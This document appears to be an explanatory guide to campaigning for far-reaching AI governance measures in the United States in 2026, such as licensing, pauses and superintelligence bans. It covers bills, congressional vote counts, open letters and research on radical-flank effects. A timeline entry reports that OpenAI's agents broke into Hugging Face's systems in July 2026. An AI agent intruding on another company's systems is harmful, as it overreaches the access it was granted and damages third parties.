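# How to campaign for far-reaching AI governance measures such as licensing

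## What advocates are asking for, and how far it is from law

AI governance is the laws, treaties, standards and institutions through which governments and companies control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of its rules require fairly little of developers, such as publishing a safety policy, reporting serious accidents or allowing an audit. Some advocates want governments to go much further and decide whether a company may build the most powerful systems at all. They have in mind frontier developers, the companies that train AI at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of these companies are American, so a campaign for such measures has to deal with the US government, even if it also works in other countries.

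### The four demands

Licensing has the most familiar form of the proposed measures. A developer would need government permission before training or releasing certain AI systems, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a medicine. The regulator could refuse permission, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it later.

A temporary pause would stop the development of advanced systems until a fixed date or until the government has met some condition, usually that a regulator exists and has written its rules. Pauses vary in which activities they would stop. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pending House bill would bar developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, and from deploying any covered system they had not already released.

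A ban on superintelligence would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. It is meant to leave weaker systems lawful, but bills define superintelligence differently, and how much present-day AI each would ban depends on its wording.

Binding international limits would commit states to keep AI development on their territory below a common ceiling and to accept compliance checks.

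The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains some version of all four demands. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists the ban, the pause, a new federal agency and a policy of seeking agreements abroad. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the licensing part, which would require government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. Other advocates ask for one thing. Irreplaceable, a group that launched a seven-figure campaign at the start of December, wants a halt to all frontier development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna wants to pause only one kind of research, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable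 AI systems. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that his planned bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

### Why audits and reporting do not satisfy supporters

Audits, incident reports and liability suits all leave the decision to build with the company, and incident reports and suits come only after something has gone wrong. Supporters of the larger demands think that is too late for a system that its makers might be unable to recall. Abdul El-Sayed, who has since won a Senate seat in Michigan, warned in Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* that there may come "a point at which we cannot act because it's too late". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' course to Russian roulette in remarks to AP, based on their own statements to governments about the danger.

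Advocates also distrust the companies, which are racing each other and can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew this lesson from the troubles of the chipmaker Nvidia, arguing that the conduct of its chief executive, whom she questioned in December, showed why Congress has to pass laws.

Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Her institute therefore wants compulsory audits of every frontier developer. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, goes further and calls for a halt. He argues that Congress moves more slowly than the technology, and that a halt would give legislators time to write a good law.

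Some of these arguments justify stronger measures than others. Someone who thinks competent inspectors could tell a safe system from a dangerous one can argue for licensing, and perhaps for a pause while the inspectors train. Arguing for a permanent ban also requires believing that nobody is likely to become able to control such a system, or that the damage from one mistake would outweigh anything gained by trying.

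Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Casar disagreed on this point on 30 November. Amodei had published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before training, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that safe development is possible. Casar replied that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) includes both statements. Both men think companies should not set the pace alone, but they disagree about whether control is achievable.

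### Why opponents reject the demands themselves

Opponents most often bring up China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that China would overtake the United States if Washington and the states regulated AI, and Amodei, who wants regulation, also insists that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first. Supporters answer with the fourth demand, limits that bind everyone. The strength of that answer depends on how likely an international agreement is. Until one exists, a national pause would let foreign developers overtake the country that paused if they are close enough behind.

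A licence also gives power to officials. When President Trump signed an order in June 2026 inviting companies to submit models for voluntary review, the White House added that it was not overseeing all new models, since such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute still objected, in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, that the order left too much to the discretion of the director of the National Security Agency. He said a government could use this discretion against a company it was fighting, as the Trump administration was then fighting Anthropic. A licensing office would have far more discretion, so his objection applies more strongly to licensing than to the order.

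Other critics object to how a ban would define the AI it forbids. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account of the dangers, AI already in use has the traits that the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid. If that is right, the bill would ban more than its stated target.

In November the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7 to 0 for a local ban on superintelligence. Mayor Kerry Thomson accepted that AI carries risks but announced a veto. She questioned how the city would identify violations and whether it would have to monitor private digital activity to do so. The ordinance's author conceded that the city could not currently enforce it but hoped it would prompt other cities to act, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026).

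A better draft could at least partly meet the last two objections, but it won't win over opponents who think the danger is imaginary. Trump took that position in September, when he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported.

### From the pause letter to the bills of 2026

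- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- **May 2023.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability.
- **October 2023.** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.
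- **October 2025.** The Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, this time for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- **June 2026.** Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the voluntary review scheme. A draft that he had refused to sign in May gave the government 90 days with a model before release, and the final order allows up to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.
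- **July 2026.** OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, on audits and emergency powers, and the AI Kill Switch Act, on the means to shut a system down.
- **September 2026.** Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. Sanders and Casar introduced their bills on 23 and 24 September. On the 29th Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal and external safety reviews, the subject of AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026); it is voluntary.
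- **November 2026.** Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

In 2023 the demands came from letter-writers and one company's chief executive. By the autumn of 2026 they had been introduced as bills with sponsors in both chambers, but had not been voted on. Both Sanders–Casar bills were still in committee in December, and bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends. Sanders intends to revive his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

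### The votes in December 2026

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will hold 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Most earlier reports gave 259 House seats, before a recount in Minnesota on 3 December added one. Republicans are the favourites in the runoffs for two Louisiana seats on 12 December.

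An ordinary bill needs a majority in each chamber. In the Senate it usually also needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic with which a minority can keep a bill from a final vote. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can override him. With every member present and every Democrat in favour, the sums come out like this:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
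|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four senators are one-eleventh of the Senate's 44 Republicans, and 11 are a quarter. In the House, 30 Republicans would be about a sixth of the party's members.

The table makes the demands look easier to pass than they are, because it counts every Democrat as a vote for any AI bill. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed, though for ordinary passage in the House this applies only after the first 42. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Legislators disagree even about preemption, which is whether a federal law should displace state AI laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, pass on a report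 that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

A simple majority of the Senate could end the filibuster, but Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that Democrats are divided. Tomasky (2026), in *Why I’m Nervous as Hell*, thinks they will fail if they leave the rule alone. Independent Voter News (2026), in *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?*, cautions that even the most sweeping reform might have no effect until 2029 because Trump holds the veto. The vote counts support this caution for AI bills that he opposes, since abolishing the filibuster would remove the gap of 4 votes but not the gaps of 30 and 11 votes for overriding a veto.

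Much therefore depends on what the president would sign. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but by 20 November he was open to working with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). On 3 December he signed a bipartisan law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. According to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, the law requires new data centres, the buildings that house AI computing, to plan for the cost of their extra electricity. Despite his veto threat, he will evidently sign a bill with Democratic sponsors, even one that puts a duty on the AI industry, when the bill as a whole helps the industry build.

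His opposition to controls on AI development itself has been much steadier. In September he maintained that the country needed only a smart president (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Hindustan Times, *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*).

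Section 3(c) of the June order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading the review scheme as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause only denies officials that power under that section, although some press accounts treat it as a prohibition on licensing. Congress could still create the power by statute, but the clause is an unusually clear sign that this president would veto such a bill.

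### How remote is each demand?

Seat counts show what Congress could do if it voted now, but they reveal little about how political support is shifting. To judge that, campaigners use two other ideas. The first is the Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, which is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political cost. It has clearly widened, though mostly among Democrats. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on "day 1", and El-Sayed won a swing state after proposing both. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes emerging bipartisan support for frameworks ranging from kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but the backers it names for a ban are all Democrats except Sanders,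 an independent who sits with them.

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters, as distinct from which side they take on it. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but that doesn't show how much the issue matters to them. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll that is closer to a measure of salience, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure is hard to interpret because the question combined the two issues. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and someone worried about electricity bills or nearby construction may have no view on superintelligence. Lau and colleagues see a mandate to address AI policy in the result, but showing a mandate for licensing or a ban would require better evidence.

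Campaigners can work inside institutions, by drafting clauses, briefing staff and bargaining over bills, or press them from outside, with advertising, protest and pressure on legislators at home. Purser's talk of "dealmaking potential" in the next Congress is part of the inside work. So is the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members and chairs from both parties, and plans to help write bills. Irreplaceable, which is modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, works from outside. Insiders mostly have to ask for things that legislators can already support, while outsiders try to change what legislators can support. Aroneanu is building a campaign on the expectation that resistance to regulation will break suddenly. He may be right, but the vote counts so far don't support that expectation.

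Of the four demands, licensing is now the least politically remote. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors in both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work in the face of imminent catastrophe, and Amodei would let the government block models that it judges unsafe. Both proposals stop short of general licensing, under which a company may not proceed until officials agree, but they give officials the power to say no, which is a good part of what a licensing regime needs. Four Republican senators might conceivably support something of this sort. Judging by his present statements, however, Trump would not sign a full licensing law, so the realistic date for one is 2029 or later, unless he changes his mind or events force him to.

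A pause is further from becoming law. It has a bill and some newly elected supporters, but the case for it depends on acting quickly, and the veto prevents that. The ban is in much the same position in Congress, and its opponents can also attack its definition without disputing the danger. Members can now propose the ban without being ridiculed in Washington, though they sometimes still are in Indiana. This has shifted the Overton window more than it has improved the odds of enactment.

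Binding international limits are still a long way off. A president has to negotiate them, and the current president has consistently opposed global supervision of AI. A formal treaty would then need the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all of them vote, the same number needed to override a veto. Other governments would also have to accept the limits, and an American midterm election wouldn't affect whether they do.

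## Deciding how much to ask for

None of the four demands is likely to become law before 2029, so a campaign has to decide whether to ask for them anyway. Some advocates make a maximal demand, asking for the whole measure they think necessary, whatever its current chance of passing. Others ask only for what the new Congress might pass. Still others make a conditional demand, asking that governments now prepare the power to slow AI development but use it only if a stated condition is met.

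### The case for each choice

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, believes that ignorance holds legislators back more than resistance does. He divides political work into four stages: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and giving them something useful to do. In his experience persuasion is the easiest stage, since legislators want themselves and everyone else to stay alive. Most of the legislators ControlAI meets have never heard of superintelligence or of the claim that it could cause human extinction. Alfour therefore wants AI policy groups to raise extinction and its remedies with every legislator, and to consider compromises only once legislators know the facts. Experts had warned him that politicians could not be told such things, but he thinks the 112 British legislators who have since backed the campaign prove them wrong.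 He also argues that people who fear extinction but tell officials only about milder worries are being dishonest.

A legislator risks very little by signing a statement, though, and may risk a lot by voting for a law that stops companies from earning money. Before voting for it, they might need to be persuaded of the whole account of the danger. The most powerful opponents also aren't acting out of ignorance. Trump has heard that AI might destroy the world and calls the idea a hoax. Alfour's diagnosis fits the many legislators who have never taken a side much better than it fits Trump, who can veto the law.

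The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has a different reason for asking for everything. Its best-known writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's understanding of AI. On that view, a law that lets companies keep racing to build it under supervision hardly reduces the danger, and only an international ban would be enough. PauseAI, a protest group that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a pause on training the most powerful general systems and an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would allow new training only if developers could guarantee safety, which could make the pause very long.

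Advocates who prefer smaller requests usually argue that, in Washington, a minor law does some good by itself and makes the next one easier to pass. They cite the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which were meant to give a government office the authority to collect information about frontier models and staff who knew how to use that information. Expanding such an office is easier than creating one. However, Trump rescinded the order. A statute would be harder to undo, so the argument is stronger for small laws than for executive orders.

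These advocates also fear that an ambitious request damages a group's credibility. Legislators have little time and judge unfamiliar groups by quick signs of credibility, so they may ignore a group's modest request if it once asked for something outlandish.

Conditional demands appeal to people who think that slowing AI may become necessary but don't know when. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not know whether AI development will need to slow, but he thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing it. The blogger Zvi, who quotes Ball in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds that countries would need diplomatic contacts, technical methods and competent officials before they could slow development together. He argues that if they start preparing only when the need is urgent, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse tools.

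In the summer of 2026, the US government used fairly crude tools to control AI models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration was acting with few rules and little transparency. The realistic alternative to powers prepared in advance may therefore be improvised ones, which should matter to both opponents and supporters of government control of AI.

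The choice depends partly on each demand's chance of becoming law multiplied by the good it would do. If a ban had a 2% chance and licensing a 40% chance, the two would be worth the same if the ban did twenty times as much good. MIRI's supporters think it would do far more than that, while someone who expects auditors to catch most dangerous systems thinks the two would do about equal good. But this calculation treats the two chances as independent, and much of the argument among campaigners is about whether asking for a ban makes licensing more or less likely.

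### Three open letters

Since 2023 advocates have put three differently worded demands to possible signatories, who could accept or refuse them by name.

| Letter | Request | When it would apply | Prominent signatories | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | 31,810 |
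| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | At once, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice | 71,390 or 134,015 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development | Tools now; slowing only if someone later decides on it | Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta | 1,224 |

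Signature totals are a poor guide to support. The statement's site and its organiser's list of letters give different figures for 2025, and the lower figure includes 5,000 names from another group's petition. Anyone could sign in 2023 and 2025, but the 2026 letter was only for employees of frontier developers.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made the most urgent demand. It called on all laboratories to stop immediately, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also proposed a long programme of regulation, with new authorities, audits, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm. But the halt could have ended after six months, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it would not affect AI research in general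 or products already on sale.

According to Fortune (2023), the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, were among the early signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and their companies did not stop. Two months later, all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the later text put more stress on extinction but called for no restrictions. The three executives were evidently more willing to acknowledge the danger than to endorse any particular remedy.

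By 2025 the organisers had dropped the fixed period and the regulatory programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* only demands a prohibition and sets two conditions for lifting it, broad scientific consensus and strong public support. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He has a point, since new medicines need approval too, but a drug maker has to satisfy one regulator and doesn't have to meet either of these conditions. The statement also doesn't name anyone to judge whether developers have met them.

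This wording attracted an unusually wide range of people. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, beside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, but names no head of a leading AI company. In the Institute's own poll, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed on the basis of the second figure that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people can dislike the present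 lack of rules and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

Senior people at the leading companies did not sign a text about slowing down until 2026. Pacing the Frontier said that the world might need more time, that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone, and that the tools for doing it together did not exist. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Zvi credits the drafting for this support, in particular the choice of "pacing" over "pause" and the decision not to spell out the full danger.

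Support was weaker among ordinary employees. Zvi cites a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. A launch-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous.

The drawback of the softer wording was that a legislator drafting a bill could not learn from the letter what its signatories would support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several signatories whose comments show the problem. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the laboratories to design the mechanisms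 voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

Altman said that OpenAI had also helped to shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That may be why the letter puts no duty on any company. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* bases its objection on the letter's appeal to everyone. The writer had recommended building a "pause button" during most of the work on a book about the AI industry, but came to think that the idea was attractive mainly because nobody could object to it. The writer argues that if the industry's project is to replace human workers altogether, preparing to pause it one day is inadequate, and the right demand is to stop.

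Pacing the Frontier, the 2026 letter, is an incomplete conditional demand because it doesn't specify what would justify slowing development. Development would continue until somebody showed a good enough reason to slow it. The 2025 statement sets conditions for ending a ban, so developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe before anyone could build it. The two texts therefore put the burden of proof on opposite sides, although supporters can describe both as asking only for precautions.

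Wording alone can't explain who signed the 2026 letter. It came out about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. Some of the same people might have signed a stronger text that month. But signing the mild one has not made Amodei, its most prominent supporter, a maximalist. He was still rejecting a pause four months later.

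### Do extreme demands help moderate ones?

Many campaigners who want licensing are glad that other groups want a ban, because they expect the demand for a ban to make licensing look reasonable. This is a version of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones. It could work in several ways. Contrast makes a moderate group look milder beside an extreme one. Anchoring pulls people's judgements toward a number they have just heard. In bargaining, retreating from a large request puts some pressure on the other side to concede something too. Familiarity works more slowly, as people hear an idea often enough that it stops sounding strange. Evidence for one of these mechanisms is not evidence for the others, and most of the research is about contrast.

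Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran the most useful experiments for this question in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, because they varied a group's demands and its tactics separately. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. With each agenda, some participants read that the group held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it. The second experiment used the same design with 1,656 participants and climate groups. The moderate agenda was a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels in cars and buildings, and the radical one was an end to all fossil fuels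 within a year.

The table gives average support for the moderate group. The agenda rows are simple averages of the published means for each condition.

| What participants had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.31 |
| Radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.15 |
| Moderate agenda | 5.11 | 70.98 |
| Radical agenda | 5.15 | 71.50 |

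Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment, a small effect. Radical agendas had no significant effect on support in either experiment. A radical agenda did make people identify somewhat more with the moderates in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate experiment.

A peaceful group with a radical agenda is the closest match to an organisation that lobbies politely for a ban on superintelligence. Support for the moderates was 0.22 points higher on the 7-point scale and 1.75 points higher on the 100-point scale with this group than with a peaceful group that had a moderate agenda. With samples of this size, differences that small could easily be chance. The radical agenda greatly reduced support for the group itself. In the animal rights experiment, that support was 2.53 with the radical agenda and 4.46 with the moderate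 one, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused.

This is poor support for the idea that a group should ask for a ban in order to help others get licensing, but it doesn't settle the matter. One reason is that ending all use of animals is deeply unpopular, while a conditional ban on superintelligence had majority support in the Institute's poll. A demand that most of the public accepts may seem extreme only to officials, and the participants were members of the public. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people outside a movement judge groups by what they do because actions are harder to fake than mission statements. They also warn that their design favoured contrast, since participants read about one group straight after the other. Over a longer period, people might stop distinguishing between the two groups, and opponents can try to encourage this. Anton Leicht, who argues against building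 a mass movement on AI at all, also worries about what such a movement would do to moderate work.

The best-known field evidence also concerns tactics. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in the result, though the study appeared in the scientific journal *Nature Sustainability*. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which fits the theory. But the study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit was in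 the news during the same fortnight.

A much larger experiment found no such benefit. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a test on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Some read about a peaceful march, and others about activists who occupied an office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. Reading about the extreme actions did not raise support for a more moderate group. It reduced support for the activists, for joining the climate movement and for policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme actions led to larger losses.

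Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether extreme tactics hurt the wider cause or only the activists who use them. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which such tactics lowered support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes work by Nylund and colleagues, who tested 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the United Kingdom. Extreme tactics turned participants against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement.

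Two studies of animal advocacy by Dasch and colleagues (2024) had different results. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, summarizes them as evidence that a radical flank can raise support for moderates and lower it for radicals. In the first study, the moderates gained. In the second, which used groups called PlanetVeg and SuperGreens, identification with the main group hardly changed, but sympathetic participants identified less with the radicals when they could compare them with moderates. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* suggests that the results may have differed because only participants in the second study learned that the two groups had split from a single group. If so, people's responses depend partly on what they know about the groups' relationship.

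Anchoring has firmer evidence behind it but a narrower use. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, confirms that more extreme starting numbers have larger effects on people's estimates. It tested only numerical judgements, so it may apply to a review period or the fine for a violation, but it doesn't cover the choice between a ban and a licence. If advocates had opened by asking for 180 days of government access to new models, Trump's June order might have allowed more than 30, though nobody can know.

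Psychologists have studied this bargaining mechanism as the "door-in-the-face" technique. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to chaperone a group of young offenders on a trip to the zoo. About 17% agreed when this was the only request, compared with 50% of those who had first refused a much larger one, to counsel young offenders every week for at least two years. The experiment included only 72 students, and later reviews have found smaller average effects. A 2012 review by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found that the technique led more people to say yes but did not reliably lead more of them to do what they had promised.

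In Cialdini's follow-up experiment, which matters more for campaigns, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request, presumably because the second person had not conceded anything. A think tank that asks for audits after PauseAI has asked for a halt is in the same position as that second person. To use the technique, a group would have to make the large demand itself and then visibly retreat from it. Groups that sincerely believe in a ban are unwilling to do this, and legislators who expect the retreat can wait for it.

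Familiarity fits the history of the pause best. A letter requested a pause in 2023, and three years later there was a bill for one in Congress. But over the same period AI systems became far more capable and several caused real incidents, so it is hard to say how much repetition contributed. An idea can also become familiar as an example of absurdity. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. People working on AI policy have heard the article cited both to make a milder proposal sound sensible and as proof that people who fear AI want crazy things.

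### Is "how radical" the right question?

Some advocates think that how a meeting with officials goes depends on who is listening, whether the campaigner can explain the idea and whether the listener has the power to act on it, rather than on how extreme the proposal is. They object that the Overton window encourages campaigners to place every proposal on a single line from mild to extreme and then argue about how far along it they dare go. One advocate asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none mentioned radical ideas. Some did complain about visitors who couldn't understand why a proposal was stuck when it needed a particular committee's approval or someone to fund it.

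The three letters support this criticism, since no single ranking from mild to extreme captures what they ask for. The prohibition in the 2025 letter sounds extreme but is meant to leave existing products alone. The 2026 letter sounds mild, but the effort it proposes would have to cover rival governments as well as rival companies, and would be far harder to organise than a domestic ban. The 2023 letter combined a short halt with a long regulatory programme.

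Defenders of caution reply that more radical proposals also tend to be more complicated, because advocates have to explain them better and they tend to involve more procedure. Amending an existing statute is modest and fairly simple, while creating an agency to license training runs is ambitious and complicated because it needs committees, money, staff and rules. A campaigner who ignores how radical a request is will therefore probably meet the same difficulty because of the request's complexity. The informal survey is also weaker evidence than it looks, because officials may be happy to hear a bold idea in conversation and still refuse to vote for it.

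They also disagree about which requests Congress is likely to grant. One person with long experience in Washington points out that Congress now passes few bills, mostly very large reforms or must-pass packages into which members insert many small provisions. He concludes that campaigners should ask for something big. The pattern only partly supports him, because a small request has its best chance in those packages.

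Each side also questions the other's motives, though this doesn't show whether a particular proposal would work. Companies benefit when any regulation sounds authoritarian, so campaigners should be slow to accept an opponent's opinion of what is reasonable. But campaign groups have donors and admirers who may reward purity and punish useful compromises.

### When each choice makes sense

A maximal demand suits a group that thinks partial laws would barely reduce the danger, or one whose audience has never heard the argument for stronger measures. If the veto keeps licensing from passing before 2029, a group gives up little by asking for a ban that can't pass by then either. It risks more when a smaller bill is close to a vote and opponents can use the ban to frighten wavering members. A group that takes this course should watch whether its supporters table amendments or raise the subject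 in committee after they sign. If none of them does, the signatures probably meant little.

Asking for what can pass suits a group with access to legislators and a bill already moving. December's permitting law suggests that a modest AI provision could still survive inside a larger bill. The usual mistake is to trim the request to suit objections that nobody has actually made, which is hard to see from outside. A group can easily check for this by asking a friendly legislator for slightly more than seems possible and listening to the reason for the refusal.

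Different groups already make all of these demands at once. Given the experiments, a licensing campaign should not count on help from groups that want a ban. Opponents may treat the two as one movement, so the campaign should be able to say in one sentence how they differ. Simpson and colleagues think that an explicit separation might increase the benefit to moderates, though they did not test this.

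Conditional demands work best when people accept that a serious danger may arrive but doubt that it has, and when the tools needed would take a long time to build. To be worth more than the letter of 2026, such a demand needs a trigger, someone with the authority to decide when it has been met, and a date by which the tools must exist. Otherwise a government can agree to the demand and do nothing. Zvi supports a trigger that a legislator could write down today, under which a developer that can't pass required safety tests must stop training frontier models until it can.

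## Writing a licensing proposal that stands up to scrutiny

A campaign for licensing has to write specific clauses, and opponents will look for the weakest one. The draft has to set out who needs a licence, at which stage of development, what evidence they must provide and which body issues the licence. It also needs a deadline for decisions, an appeal process, penalties and perhaps an expiry date. A future regulator can reasonably set the test procedures. Campaigners often want to leave the other details to the regulator too, but legislators will want to know who could be imprisoned before they vote for prison sentences.

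Some campaigners write the bill themselves. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. Its main use for now is therefore to give ministers and critics a text to argue about.

### Two American drafts

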